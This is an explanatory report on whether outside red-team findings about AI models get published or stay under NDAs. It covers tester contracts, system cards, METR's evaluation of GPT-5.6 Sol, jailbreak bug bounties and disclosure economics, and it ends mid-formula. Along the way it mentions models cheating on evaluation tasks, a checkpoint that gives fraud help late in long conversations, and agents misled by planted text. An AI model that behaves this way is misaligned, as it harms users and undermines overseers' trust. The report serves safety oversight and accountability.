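# Publishing AI red team findings or keeping them under non-disclosure agreements

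## How a red team finding reaches the public

External red teaming is testing in which people from outside an AI company try to make its model fail or to get past its safeguards. The testers may be paid specialists, nonprofit evaluators or government institutes. They usually work before the model is released, and they usually first sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids them to reveal what the company has defined as confidential. When the model comes out, the company reports some of their results in a system card, a document that describes the model's capabilities, risks, tests and safeguards. Other results appear in the testers' own reports or in a risk report, a longer argument about how dangerous a model or a company's use of AI is, which may be published separately from a release. Some results are never published. The company makes most, but not all, of the decisions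 between testing and publication.

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the term "red team" to the US military of the 1960s, where such a team modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union, and then to computer security. The paper also reviews 104 research papers and six exercises on AI models, and finds no agreed definition of red teaming. OpenAI, in a response to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defined it as a structured process for probing AI systems for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or "infrastructural threats". Nearly any safety test fits that description, though OpenAI has since made finer distinctions.

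### Kinds of outside testing

OpenAI's 2025 post *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* sorts outside assessors' work into three forms and distinguishes these from red teaming.

In an independent evaluation, an outside team uses its own methods and makes a claim about what the model can do. For GPT-5, such teams evaluated areas including long autonomous work, scheming, planning laboratory experiments and offensive hacking. In a methodology review, outsiders examine the company's own methods and results. OpenAI chose this form for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI's staff had retrained the model to estimate the worst that a malicious user could do with it, and few organisations outside the large companies have the equipment to repeat such an experiment. The reviewers sent recommendations instead, and OpenAI recorded which ones it adopted and why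 it declined the rest.

In subject-matter expert probing, specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and answer a survey. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave a panel of experts a version that answers any request, including harmful ones, and asked them to work through biological scenarios they devised themselves. The experts then scored how much the model would help someone like themselves, compared with a novice. OpenAI uses "red teaming" more narrowly, to mean stress-testing particular safeguards and producing data the company can use to build later tests.

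These labels matter for publication because each kind of work gives the tester something different to publish. An independent evaluator reaches a conclusion they could defend in their own report, whereas a survey respondent contributes to a set of answers that only the company holds. But in all of this work, an outsider learns something non-public on terms agreed with the company. The broad sense of external red teaming, which includes evaluations of dangerous capabilities and behaviour as well as attacks on safeguards, is therefore the useful one for questions of disclosure.

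### How outside testing entered the system card

According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), the company brought in outside experts to test its image generator, DALL-E 2, in early 2022. Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) says there were 23 of them. One of their main suggestions was to limit the first release to trusted users. OpenAI did so, and about 400 people had access at the time of the article. The company also published a document on the model's risks and limitations, which Vox called a model card. Some developers still use that name for what others call a system card.

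A year later the format was much larger. OpenAI (2023) included "an extensive system card" in its technical report on GPT-4, submitted in March of that year. The *GPT-4 System Card* describes the model and the measures around it, such as usage rules, access controls and monitoring for abuse. OpenAI had begun recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and engaged more than 50. It also arranged for the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, to test whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and reported the conclusion that it probably could not yet. The opening paragraph of OpenAI's later *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) lists outside red teaming among the things such a card reports, along with risk evaluations and mitigations.

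### One finding, stage by stage

In a hypothetical case, a nonprofit evaluator is testing a chat model before release. The model refuses when a tester asks outright for help writing fraudulent messages, but eventually gives that help in 12 of 40 long conversations.

The evaluator can only find this if the company gives it access to the right version of the model. The company picks the testers, the date and the checkpoint, a saved version of the model that may differ from the one on sale later. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the trade-offs. Testing a checkpoint without safeguards shows what the model can do, but the results may be obsolete once the company adds its protections. Testing the released product shows the protections as users meet them, but by then users already have the product. An evaluator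 given only the unprotected version would have had no refusal to get past, and so no finding. The paper adds that a company may keep testing in-house where intellectual property or legal concerns make outside testing impractical, in which case there would be no outside finding to publish.

Once it has access, the tester decides what to try, but the company sets the scope, writes the instructions and supplies the interface. What the tester finds also depends on how much time it has. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, crowdsourced testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and some testers with little time kept returning to the kinds of harm that were easiest to produce. In two other cases, red teaming went on for six or seven months before release. Testers working on the short tasks could easily miss a weakness that appears only late in long conversations.

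The tester then sends the company a private report. According to Ahmad and colleagues, it usually contains the prompts and the model's answers, a category, a risk level and notes on how the tester arrived at that level. Company staff then decide whether an existing policy covers the behaviour and whether the behaviour violates it. If no policy applies, they decide whether to write one. Testers and companies can disagree about what is acceptable, as the white paper acknowledges. In the invented case, the company might read the 12 conversations, conclude that the messages amount to pushy advertising, and end its review without anyone outside knowing that there had been a disagreement.

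If the company accepts the finding, it decides what to fix and whether to delay the release while it does so. All six exercises reviewed by Feffer and colleagues found problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model. The review notes that outside teams may be more willing than internal ones to recommend withholding a model, but often have no power to enforce it. Outsiders did change the terms of release for DALL-E 2, which was not among the six. The review also found that companies often left out the specifics of their fixes, so outsiders could hardly tell whether a fix was adequate. OpenAI wrote of GPT-4 that it had reduced risk in many of the areas its experts identified and that "many risks still remain".

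If retraining removes a weakness that a red team found, the company may see little reason to report a fault in a model that nobody can use. Under coordinated disclosure, a convention in software security, the finder reports a flaw privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes it. Whether a tester of AI models may publish depends on its contract.

The company publishes its own summary, the system card, with the release and chooses what goes in it. Ahmad and colleagues list details that a developer "might choose to disclose", including the versions tested and when, the categories of testing, the testers' backgrounds, and selected examples that influenced decisions. Some findings are reported well. Testers of GPT-4o noticed that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's own voice. OpenAI built protections and a test for the fault, and described the episode in the system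 card. The invented finding might instead shrink to a sentence saying that outside testers found some weaknesses in extended conversations, which the company has since addressed. That would be true, but a reader could do nothing with it without the 12, the 40 or the checkpoint.

There can be a good reason to keep a published finding brief, because an attack may be an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. Ahmad and colleagues give the example of a technique that is not yet widely known. The amount published also varied across the six cases that Feffer and colleagues reviewed. Examples of harmful output became public in three of them, and in one of those three the company released a full set of 38,961 attacks.

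If the evaluator wants to publish its own account, it usually has to pass publication review, in which the company reads the text before it appears and can ask for changes, remove passages or refuse approval. OpenAI says it reviews and approves such publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and its contracts treat even the outputs of unreleased versions as confidential. A company might redact the example conversations and leave the count, or redact both. If it refuses approval, the public sees only what the company put in its card.

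The remaining route to the public is the evaluator's own report, which the evaluator itself may never publish. Writing it takes staff time, and if the evaluator hopes to test the company's next model, it has a reason to soften what it says. Some reports are published. OpenAI lists METR's report on GPT-5, Apollo Research's on o1 and Irregular's on GPT-5 as work that appeared after OpenAI reviewed it. The value of such a report to a reader depends partly on who has editorial control, the final say over the text.

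### Four levels of disclosure

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) sets out a four-level scale for how much the public might learn in the end. The paper is about embedded assessments, in which outsiders get employee-like access to a company's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices, but the scale fits ordinary pre-release testing just as well. The scale applies to the invented finding as follows.

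| Level | What the public learns | What a reader can check | What a reader cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | Nothing | Nothing | Whether any test took place |
| A statement that a review took place | The company's name, the purpose of the test and its dates | Whether outsiders looked at this risk before release | What they found, and whether the company acted on it |
| A summary report | Long conversations weaken the safeguard; what access the evaluator had, its main doubts and its advice | Whether the access was broad enough for the conclusion, and whether the company answered the advice | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion |
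| A detailed report | The 12 in 40, how the evaluator ran and judged the conversations, and what it left unresolved | The reasoning from evidence to conclusion, and gaps in it | Anything the company redacted |

Charnock and colleagues warn that the second level, a bare statement that an evaluation took place, could create a false sense of security if people take a company's participation as a sign that its practices are sound. Readers who learn that a respected evaluator spent three weeks on a model will tend to assume that the evaluator found nothing terrible, though the statement gives no evidence of that.

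At the third level, the parties may disagree over what belongs in a summary, and there may be pressure to omit a near miss because it did no actual harm, even where it exposed an important weakness. Detailed reports leave less room for such omissions, but they take longer to prepare and review, and carry more risk of exposing vulnerabilities or trade secrets. They can also be redacted, so Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to add a public note on whether the removed material mattered to the conclusions.

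An agreement can also limit how much of a finding becomes public after the work is done. Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause that lets the developer block the findings, while the purpose and dates of the engagement still become public. The developer could then block a detailed report on the fraud problem, and the public would learn only that someone had tested for fraud.

The scale measures how much is disclosed and doesn't account for who wrote it. In the summaries Charnock and colleagues have in mind, the evaluator writes the text and keeps editorial control, while the company may correct errors and ask for narrow redactions. A paragraph about outside testing in a system card may be just as long, but the company chooses which findings to include and how to word them. Its readers lack the evidence, as they would at the third level, and they also lack an independent author.

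Findings that stop early leave little trace, so it is hard to observe directly how often findings fail to reach the public and where they stop. The evidence comes from contract texts, economic and security arguments, comparisons of company summaries with testers' reports on the same model, ratings of many system cards, cases of findings that leaked or came out late, engagements on unusual terms, and laws and standards. A contract shows what a company could have stopped, which may be more than it did stop. Comparing a company's summary with a tester's report is possible only where the tester managed to publish a report.

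## What the confidentiality agreements say

Few of the contracts that outside testers sign are public. The most detailed wording available comes from OpenAI, which appended excerpts from its agreements with outside testers to its post of 19 November 2025. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, and they come from more than one agreement. Two passages call the tester a "Supplier" and concern people who perform services for OpenAI. Another refers to a "Researcher", uses different defined terms and leaves more room to publish. This report calls these the supplier terms and the researcher terms. A given tester may have signed either version or something else.

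### The supplier terms

Under the supplier terms, a tester may use her own work for research, academic publication and teaching, on three conditions. The use must be non-commercial. It must not disclose OpenAI's confidential information unless OpenAI has expressly agreed in writing beforehand. And she must submit the text to OpenAI and get its written approval before "any publication or disclosure", even if the text contains nothing confidential. "Disclosure" also seems to cover a private briefing for a journalist or a colleague at another institute.

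The clause describes the purpose of OpenAI's review as checking confidentiality and accuracy but doesn't limit the review to those checks, and the excerpt sets no deadline for an answer. A tester who wants to publish her report on launch day therefore depends on how quickly OpenAI's staff read it. OpenAI left out some of the text, so the full agreement may cover both points.

The broad definition of confidential information includes OpenAI's "Non-Public Models", their outputs, and any work that the tester "created or discovered" by using them. That covers the transcripts of her conversations with the model, and any percentage she calculated or judgement about risk she made from them. A separate clause makes all of the supplier's work product confidential, whichever model it came from, along with any information about OpenAI's business, products or technology that the tester gains access to.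 It exempts information that is already public through no fault of hers, that she already had, or that she received from someone entitled to share it.

A model is non-public if OpenAI has not released it to the general public by the tester's proposed publication date. If she tests the final version in May and OpenAI releases it in June, it no longer counts as non-public when she proposes to publish in July. But the definition applies to "versions and snapshots" separately, so earlier checkpoints stay non-public unless OpenAI releases them too. Results from versions with their safeguards removed also remain confidential after launch, because the version OpenAI sells has safeguards.

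It is unclear whether a model that only some customers can use counts as released to the general public. *Complaint* (2026), which the US nonprofit Protect Democracy filed to obtain government records, alleges that OpenAI negotiated a private agreement with the US government in late June 2026 to limit its most advanced models to vetted partners. Protect Democracy makes this allegation "on information and belief" and has yet to prove it. A model sold this way would probably still be non-public under OpenAI's definition, so businesses could be relying on it while testers were unable to publish what they had found.

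The supplier terms also make the agreement's terms confidential. Without OpenAI's consent, a tester can't show her readers what she promised not to reveal, and two evaluators who tested the same model can't compare their contracts. OpenAI has published part of the wording, but a reader of a particular report still can't tell which version its writer signed.

### The researcher terms

The researcher terms list exceptions to a duty of confidentiality. The most useful exception for a tester concerns released models. Without needing approval, she may include information in a non-commercial research or academic publication if it results from a version that OpenAI has made "generally available to the public". The clause explicitly excludes results and outputs from other versions, but she can publish those if OpenAI approves in writing.

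The wording leaves some doubt about who benefits. A paper from a university laboratory is plainly non-commercial research, but a free report from a security company that hopes to attract customers with it may not be.

The duty of confidentiality ends two years after the information is disclosed, except that trade secrets stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. Another exception covers information that people without access to OpenAI's secrets developed independently. A tester may also disclose what a law or court order requires, but she must try to limit the disclosure, seek confidential treatment and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. This exception would not cover a tester who merely thinks a regulator ought to know about a flaw, though some laws restrict what any NDA can forbid.

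### A flaw in an early checkpoint

The invented fraud finding shows how the two sets of terms work. In March, an early checkpoint helps a tester with fraudulent messages in 12 of 40 long conversations. The company retrains the model and releases a later version on 1 June. That day, the tester opens an ordinary customer account and repeats the 40 conversations with the released model, which helps in 5 of them.

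| When she wants to publish | Under the supplier terms | Under the researcher terms |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Nothing about the finding without written approval | Nothing about the finding without written approval |
| On launch day | The 12 in 40 needs approval; the 5 in 40 probably does too | The 5 in 40 needs no approval in non-commercial research; the 12 in 40 does |
| Two years on | The 12 in 40 still needs approval, as the excerpts contain no time limit | The 12 in 40 needs no approval, unless it is a trade secret |

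Before launch, both versions have the same effect. It is less clear whether she may tell anyone that she is testing a model. The supplier terms make the agreement's terms confidential and do not mention its existence. But the existence of an unreleased model is information about OpenAI's products, so a careful tester would not tell anyone about the testing.

On launch day, a tester under the researcher terms can publish the failure rate of 5 in 40 because it came from a version that everyone can use. She can't add that the rate used to be 12 in 40. Her readers would learn that the product has a weakness, but not that the company had known about it for months and only partly fixed it. If the retest had found no failures, she could have published only that reassuring result.

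The company might object even to her publishing the 5 in 40 figure, because she only knew to try long conversations from what she had seen in the checkpoint. The wording doesn't settle whether the retest findings "result from" the released version or the checkpoint. The more natural reading favours her, since anyone could have run the same conversations that day.

Her position under the supplier terms is worse. If the retest was part of her work for OpenAI, it is work product, which is confidential and needs approval to publish. If she ran it independently, it may not be work product, but a supplier also promises not to use confidential information "in any way" except to perform services for OpenAI. Her knowledge of the weakness is confidential, and she used it to design the retest. A stranger who had signed nothing could run the same 40 conversations on launch day and publish without OpenAI's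 approval.

The time limit in the researcher terms would release the 12 in 40 result after two years, but it isn't clear when that period begins. The clause counts from the "disclosure" of the information, but nobody told the tester about the weakness; she produced the evidence herself by typing into the model. If the model's answers count as information that OpenAI disclosed to her, the period began in March, on the day of the test. OpenAI could also argue that the finding is a trade secret, meaning information with commercial value that its owner takes care to keep secret. That would be hard to argue about the bad behaviour of a checkpoint nobody uses any more, but easier if the finding revealed something about how OpenAI trains its models. The excerpts don't state who would decide such a dispute.

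A tester whose contract required her to delete her transcripts would have little to publish when the two years were up. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the Royal United Services Institute made with Google's support, recommends that contracts include data destruction requirements. It also recommends that testers report dual-use capabilities to the developer within a fixed number of hours. OpenAI's excerpts contain neither requirement.

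The delay matters because companies replace models quickly. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, lists its evaluations and their dates in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. It reported on OpenAI's GPT-4o on 7 August 2024 and on eight more OpenAI models over the next two years, from o1-preview to GPT-5.6 Sol. A finding about GPT-4o that could not be published until the end of that period would have been mainly of historical interest.

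### How approval worked for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol gives the best account of how a company uses its right of approval. METR estimated that the model could complete half of the software tasks that take a person about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, or more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust.

In a "note on independence" at the start of the post, METR explains that it had worked under a standard NDA and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. A footnote describes an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the text for confidentiality and intellectual property, not to approve METR's conclusions about safety or risk. METR adds that it didn't change its conclusions or tone because of the review, or make any other changes it considered problematic. It could also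 freely publish the parts of the evaluation that depended only on information that is now public.

METR acknowledges in the same footnote that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so it asks readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR still supports the arrangement as a step forward, and thinks it is reasonable for developers to check that a report doesn't accidentally reveal sensitive technical details.

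Much of what METR concluded depended on non-public information. Because its own measurements were uncertain, METR relied partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, along with the long-term trend in AI capabilities, to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and so would not enable fully automated AI research. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents in which the model misbehaved inside the company. METR took these as a sign that OpenAI could detect bad behaviour, and used them in its argument that more serious misalignment would probably be noticed too. These two conclusions matter most for judging whether the model is dangerous, and an evaluator with only public access could not have reached them in the same way, though it could have repeated some of the software tasks.

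METR's experience is good evidence that OpenAI did not interfere with this post, but weaker evidence about other testers. If OpenAI had refused to let an evaluator publish its conclusions, the evaluator might have been unable to disclose the refusal, so the public will tend to hear about reviews that went well. The understanding was also informal, and OpenAI could abandon it without breaking the contract. METR worked under other agreements in 2026 that gave the company no right of approval.

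An evaluator that tests a model without the developer's involvement needs no approval to publish, but it can test only what the public can use. METR marks three of the fifteen reports on its list "no company involvement", all on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. By contrast, OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual guardrails and access to the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering.

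### What five companies report

Other developers have published much less about their terms. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, compared external testing at eight companies. Its table has only "Not Mentioned" for Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, but describes publication rights for the other five.

| Company and model | What outside testers may publish | Basis for the entry |
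|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Their own reports, after company review and possible redaction | Unclear on this point |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Independent tests of the released model, without approval; pre-release work, after review and possible redaction | Unclear, but the published researcher terms agree with it |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | No right to publish stated | Company's survey answers and technical report |
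| xAI, Grok-4 | Their own reports, after company review or possible redaction | Company's survey answers |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Their own reports, without approval, once the model is out | Company's survey answers |

A survey answer is weaker evidence than a contract because it is a company's description of its own practice, and it may simplify the terms or leave out conditions. OpenAI's entry, for example, includes the right to publish independent tests of a released model without approval. That fits the researcher terms well and supports the tester who repeats her conversations on launch day, but the entry omits the supplier terms, which are stricter. Other companies' entries may differ from their contracts in similar ways.

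xAI's entry is harder still to check. The company told the institute that outsiders had tested Grok-4 and that it had given testers more than five weeks with a version trained without refusals, but it did not name them. Readers who don't know who the testers were can't ask them whether they tried to publish, or look for their reports.

Z.ai reported the most permissive terms of the five. It named one organisation it had worked with, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to a Chinese government ministry. Such a body may need more than the company's permission to publish.

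According to the institute, Google DeepMind's testers, some of which were civil society organisations, chose their own methods. They gave their data and analyses to the company, whose own experts rated the severity of the harms and wrote the reports. The entry doesn't mention any right for testers to publish their own reports, but that isn't evidence that they were banned from doing so.

The institute also recorded that OpenAI has the final say on what goes into the system card. Before release, OpenAI shows evaluators its summary of their findings so that they can confirm it is accurate, and it publishes excerpts that both sides have agreed on. An evaluator can therefore correct a mistake in the summary but can't insist that OpenAI include a finding it has left out.

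### Bug bounties

Companies also run bug bounties, which pay individuals for each valid report of a flaw. Some bounties are for jailbreaks, techniques for getting a model to give answers that its safeguards are supposed to prevent. The confidentiality terms for jailbreak bounties are stricter than OpenAI's researcher terms, because they can apply even after the model is on sale.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) sets out the clearest rules. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. Participants must sign an NDA. They may reveal that the programme exists and that they take part in it, but they need Anthropic's permission to reveal any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", the test questions, details of the safeguards, information about the models, or who else is taking part. Anthropic may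 keep, share or publish participants' submissions indefinitely.

Unlike coordinated disclosure in software security, Anthropic's programme doesn't free the finder to publish once the company has fixed the flaw. The programme aims partly to find universal jailbreaks in deployed systems, so a finding may concern a product the public has used for months. Anthropic also wants participants to report jailbreaks already circulating in public. Its help page mentions no exemption from confidentiality for these, though the NDA may contain one.

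OpenAI has used similar terms. Its *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) opened for applications on 25 August 2025, after GPT-5 was released, and placed "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under an NDA. The same sentence appears in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which offered $25,000 for one prompt that could get the model to answer five biological questions. This wording appears to cover failed attempts as well as successful ones. A participant who spent a month failing to break the safeguards could not publish that result, although it would be useful evidence that the safeguards work.

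In July 2026, OpenAI made the biology bounty a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Participants still sign an NDA. The announcement doesn't describe what the NDA covers, but the earlier terms probably still apply.

OpenAI also runs a public programme for other safety problems. OpenAI (2026) announced it in March, asking for reports of agents that leak users' data or take harmful actions after reading text planted by an attacker. Such an attack must succeed at least half the time to qualify. The programme excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI covers in periodic private campaigns. The announcement contains no confidentiality terms, so readers can't tell from it whether someone who reports a misbehaving agent may later publish the report. OpenAI also has a bounty for conventional security flaws, with rules on a separate page.

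### Government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute) are government bodies that do much of the official testing. Much less is public about their agreements with developers than about OpenAI's contracts.

The US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, signed memoranda of understanding (MOUs) with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. NIST's press release *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes access to major new models before and after their release. In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson describing the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI as ongoing, with "updated MOUs".

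NIST's announcement of the 2026 agreements, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Companies often gave CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The announcement doesn't mention whether CAISI may publish its results or whether a company may stop it from doing so, and NIST did not publish the agreements themselves. When no report on a model appears, an outsider can't tell whether the company objected, CAISI chose not to write one, or the results were classified. With a private evaluator, usually only the company has a reason to withhold findings, but here the government may also have its own reasons.

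Some of CAISI's work becomes public when companies choose to write about it. OpenAI, for example, has described how CAISI's experts looked for security vulnerabilities in its agent products, including ChatGPT Agent.

UK AISI has published some of its results. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says the institute had reported on tests of four large language models and carried out several pre-release tests. Hurel and colleagues say it assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI "voluntary collaborations". This means the companies can decline to take part, but the phrase doesn't show whether they can edit or block a report once they have agreed. The terms may be public, but they are not easy to find.

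The White House has a separate framework for reviewing models before release, which the government has refused to publish. President Trump called for the framework in an executive order of June 2026. According to Protect Democracy, under the order developers would give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before anyone else. Companies take part voluntarily. An outside tester that was not one of the government's chosen partners might therefore have to wait until that period ended and have less time to test before launch.

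Protect Democracy requested the text in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the nonprofit. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on a small news site, reports that the government found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld every page. One record is a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The exemptions the government cited for it include the one for classified information, although Protect Democracy's complaint describes a White House official acknowledging in August that the framework was not classified.

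## The arguments for confidentiality and for publication

Confidentiality agreements for outside testers cover much more than instructions for attacking a model. Lee (2024) wrote in *No Safety Without Standards* that publishing red team findings holds companies to account but may also show attackers what to do. Companies have other reasons for secrecy, and each justifies withholding a different part of a finding.

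### What confidentiality protects

The case for secrecy is clearest for information hazards. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns that releasing exact prompts, reusable templates or procedures for altering prompts can make misuse easier. It recommends publishing aggregate results and giving the detailed evidence only to affected organisations and authorised reviewers.

This argument applies much more strongly to the method of an attack than to its result. In the invented fraud case, a criminal could learn from the transcripts what to type. Learning that long conversations weaken the safeguard would save him some time. The figure of 12 in 40 would hardly help him, though a customer would want to know it. OpenAI already gives attackers reason to think a weakness exists by advertising bounties for getting past its biological safeguards. This counts against a company's possible objection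 that any sign of weakness encourages people to look for it.

Test questions need protection for a different reason. If a developer trains its next model on them, even by accident, a good score may show only that the answers were in its training data. The MLCommons document makes this point too, and the tester has as much interest in secrecy here as the developer does. Testers can still publish the scores, but readers can't judge whether the questions were any good without seeing them. Testers can partly address this by releasing a sample, or by publishing old questions once they stop using them.

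Trade secrets are a more serious problem when testers get deep access. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator working in a company's offices may overhear conversations or see systems unrelated to the assessment. Even basic facts about a model can be commercially sensitive. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company revealing how it divides its computing power. Rivals who saw a large shift towards internal research might feel pressure to speed up their own. The paper concludes that companies can manage most such risks by publishing summaries, giving details to regulators or auditors, and releasing some facts after a short delay.

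Employment restrictions can also help. Certain senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar cooling-off periods for evaluators, and argue that with strong enough restrictions an evaluator could pose less risk than the company's own employees, who may be free to join a competitor directly. A model's failure rate is also rarely much of a secret once the model is on sale, because any competitor can measure it.

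Testers can also be hacked. Hurel and colleagues list seven kinds of security risk from outside access, including model theft and stolen credentials. They describe a stalemate in which developers restrict access because they worry about security, leaving evaluators without the information they need. That worry is reasonable, since METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. The risk of hacking is a good reason to secure testers' computers, but not to keep their conclusions private.

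Confidentiality can also give testers access they would not otherwise have. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how the company gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its biological safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and the chain of thought of the models that monitor for misuse. The two teams met about once a week from May to August 2025. A company would be unlikely to give this access to someone who might publish everything she saw. Employees may also be more candid in private. Charnock and colleagues expect that some will tell a visiting evaluator about concerns they have not raised with management, while others may censor themselves because an evaluator is present.

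A company can protect what it shows a tester without controlling the tester's conclusions. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a public risk report for which METR used the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information from all four. Such access requires an agreement about sensitive details, but the company doesn't need the right to block publication altogether.

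The remaining worry is that voluntary assessments put honest companies at a disadvantage. A company that invites evaluators in takes on legal and reputational risks that a company which refuses avoids. Charnock and colleagues note, for instance, that an evaluator's records may become evidence in court. A US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Such risks could discourage companies from taking part or lead them to allow less access. Charnock and colleagues reply that developers will largely have to accept these risks, because an assessment that could never produce bad news would give no assurance. They are right, but developers can still decline to take part. The disadvantage would mostly disappear if every developer had to accept similar assessments.

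### What publication adds

Publication lets people check what a company claims. For example, OpenAI reports that UK AISI thought the biological safeguards had become substantially stronger over the summer of 2025. Readers would need UK AISI's own account to know whether it attached conditions to that judgement. Charnock and colleagues, in their paper on internal deployments, add that disclosures create a record that people can compare with a company's later claims and conduct. In a June 2025 post, *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?*, METR gave its views on what information outsiders need.

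A regulator could check the findings in private, including evidence that would be dangerous to publish. This works well if the regulator has the staff and the legal power to act. But the public then has to trust the regulator instead of the company, with little evidence about how well it does its job. For example, the public can't tell from the number of evaluations CAISI has completed whether any of them found something that should have delayed a release.

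Publication also helps other companies, because some attacks work on models from several developers. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI. Eight had some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations, but recipients did not share reports by default, so finders had to contact each affected company themselves. Under an NDA, a tester who finds a weakness in one company's unreleased model may be unable to warn a rival whose product she suspects has it too.

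Companies could learn from each other without publishing anything. Longpre and colleagues built a reporting system that can send one report to several developers and coordinating bodies. This would be safer than publishing a flaw that nobody has fixed yet, but it would leave out anyone who is not a recipient, such as a university group that studies safeguards or a small company that runs a downloaded model.

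The argument that publication pressures developers to fix flaws is harder to judge. Charnock and colleagues observe that a developer faces no public pressure to deal with a flaw if nobody outside knows about it. Its managers may postpone an expensive repair to work on a product that customers are asking for. Publicity gives them more reason to make the repair, but it may also push companies to fix embarrassing failures before dangerous ones, because an offensive joke makes a better headline than a weakness in laboratory safeguards that only a specialist would recognise.

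The last argument is that if companies can stop unfavourable reports, the published ones will look better than the full set of results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that none of 12 developers had committed to letting outsiders write their reports independently and without suppression. Readers could correct for this by treating every missing report as bad news, and economists have studied when they would do so.

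### What outsiders can infer from silence

In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed how companies might reveal nearly everything without any law requiring it. Suppose every developer has a safety score between 0 and 100, with all scores equally likely. Everyone knows that each developer has a score, and a developer can publish its score or keep quiet but can't lie.

If all the developers stayed silent, outsiders would assume an average score of 50, so every developer above 50 would gain by publishing. Outsiders would then know that the silent developers scored between 0 and 50 and would assume an average of 25. Developers above 25 would then publish, which would lower the assumed average for the rest to 12.5, and so on. In the end, only a developer with a score of zero would have nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unraveling.

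Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not hurt their firm's earnings. In his model, outsiders don't know whether the manager has any information. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives a simple example of the same idea. A seller tests a product, but the test is sometimes inconclusive. If the result is bad, the seller says nothing, and buyers can't distinguish him from a seller whose test was inconclusive.

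Outsiders are in much the same position with AI models. Under its confidentiality rules, METR (2026) treats the name of the developer it is working with and the timing of the evaluation as some of its most restricted information. Its staff refer to unreleased models by codenames such as "playful-panda". METR even warns them against confirming that it doesn't have access to a model, since a series of denials would show which models it does have access to. An outsider who sees no METR report on a new model therefore can't tell whether METR found something alarming or never tested it.

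Because the scores are uniform, we can calculate how much this matters. Suppose 50 out of 100 developers have results, and outsiders know the proportion but not which developers they are. The other 50 have nothing to publish, and their models would score 50 on average if tested. A developer with a result publishes it if the score is higher than the average outsiders assume for silent developers. The cutoff is the score at which publishing and silence are equally good for the developer.

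That cutoff is about 41.4. Of the 50 developers with results, 41.4%, or 20.7, score below it and stay silent. Their average score is also 20.7, halfway between 0 and 41.4. The average for everyone who is silent is then:

(50 × 50 + 20.7 × 20.7) ÷ 70.7 = 41.4

Outsiders would assume that a developer that doesn't publish scored 41, so a developer that scored 45 does better by publishing, and one that scored 30 does better by keeping its score confidential.

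For any proportion *p* of developers with results, the cutoff *t* is the score that equals the average of the silent group:

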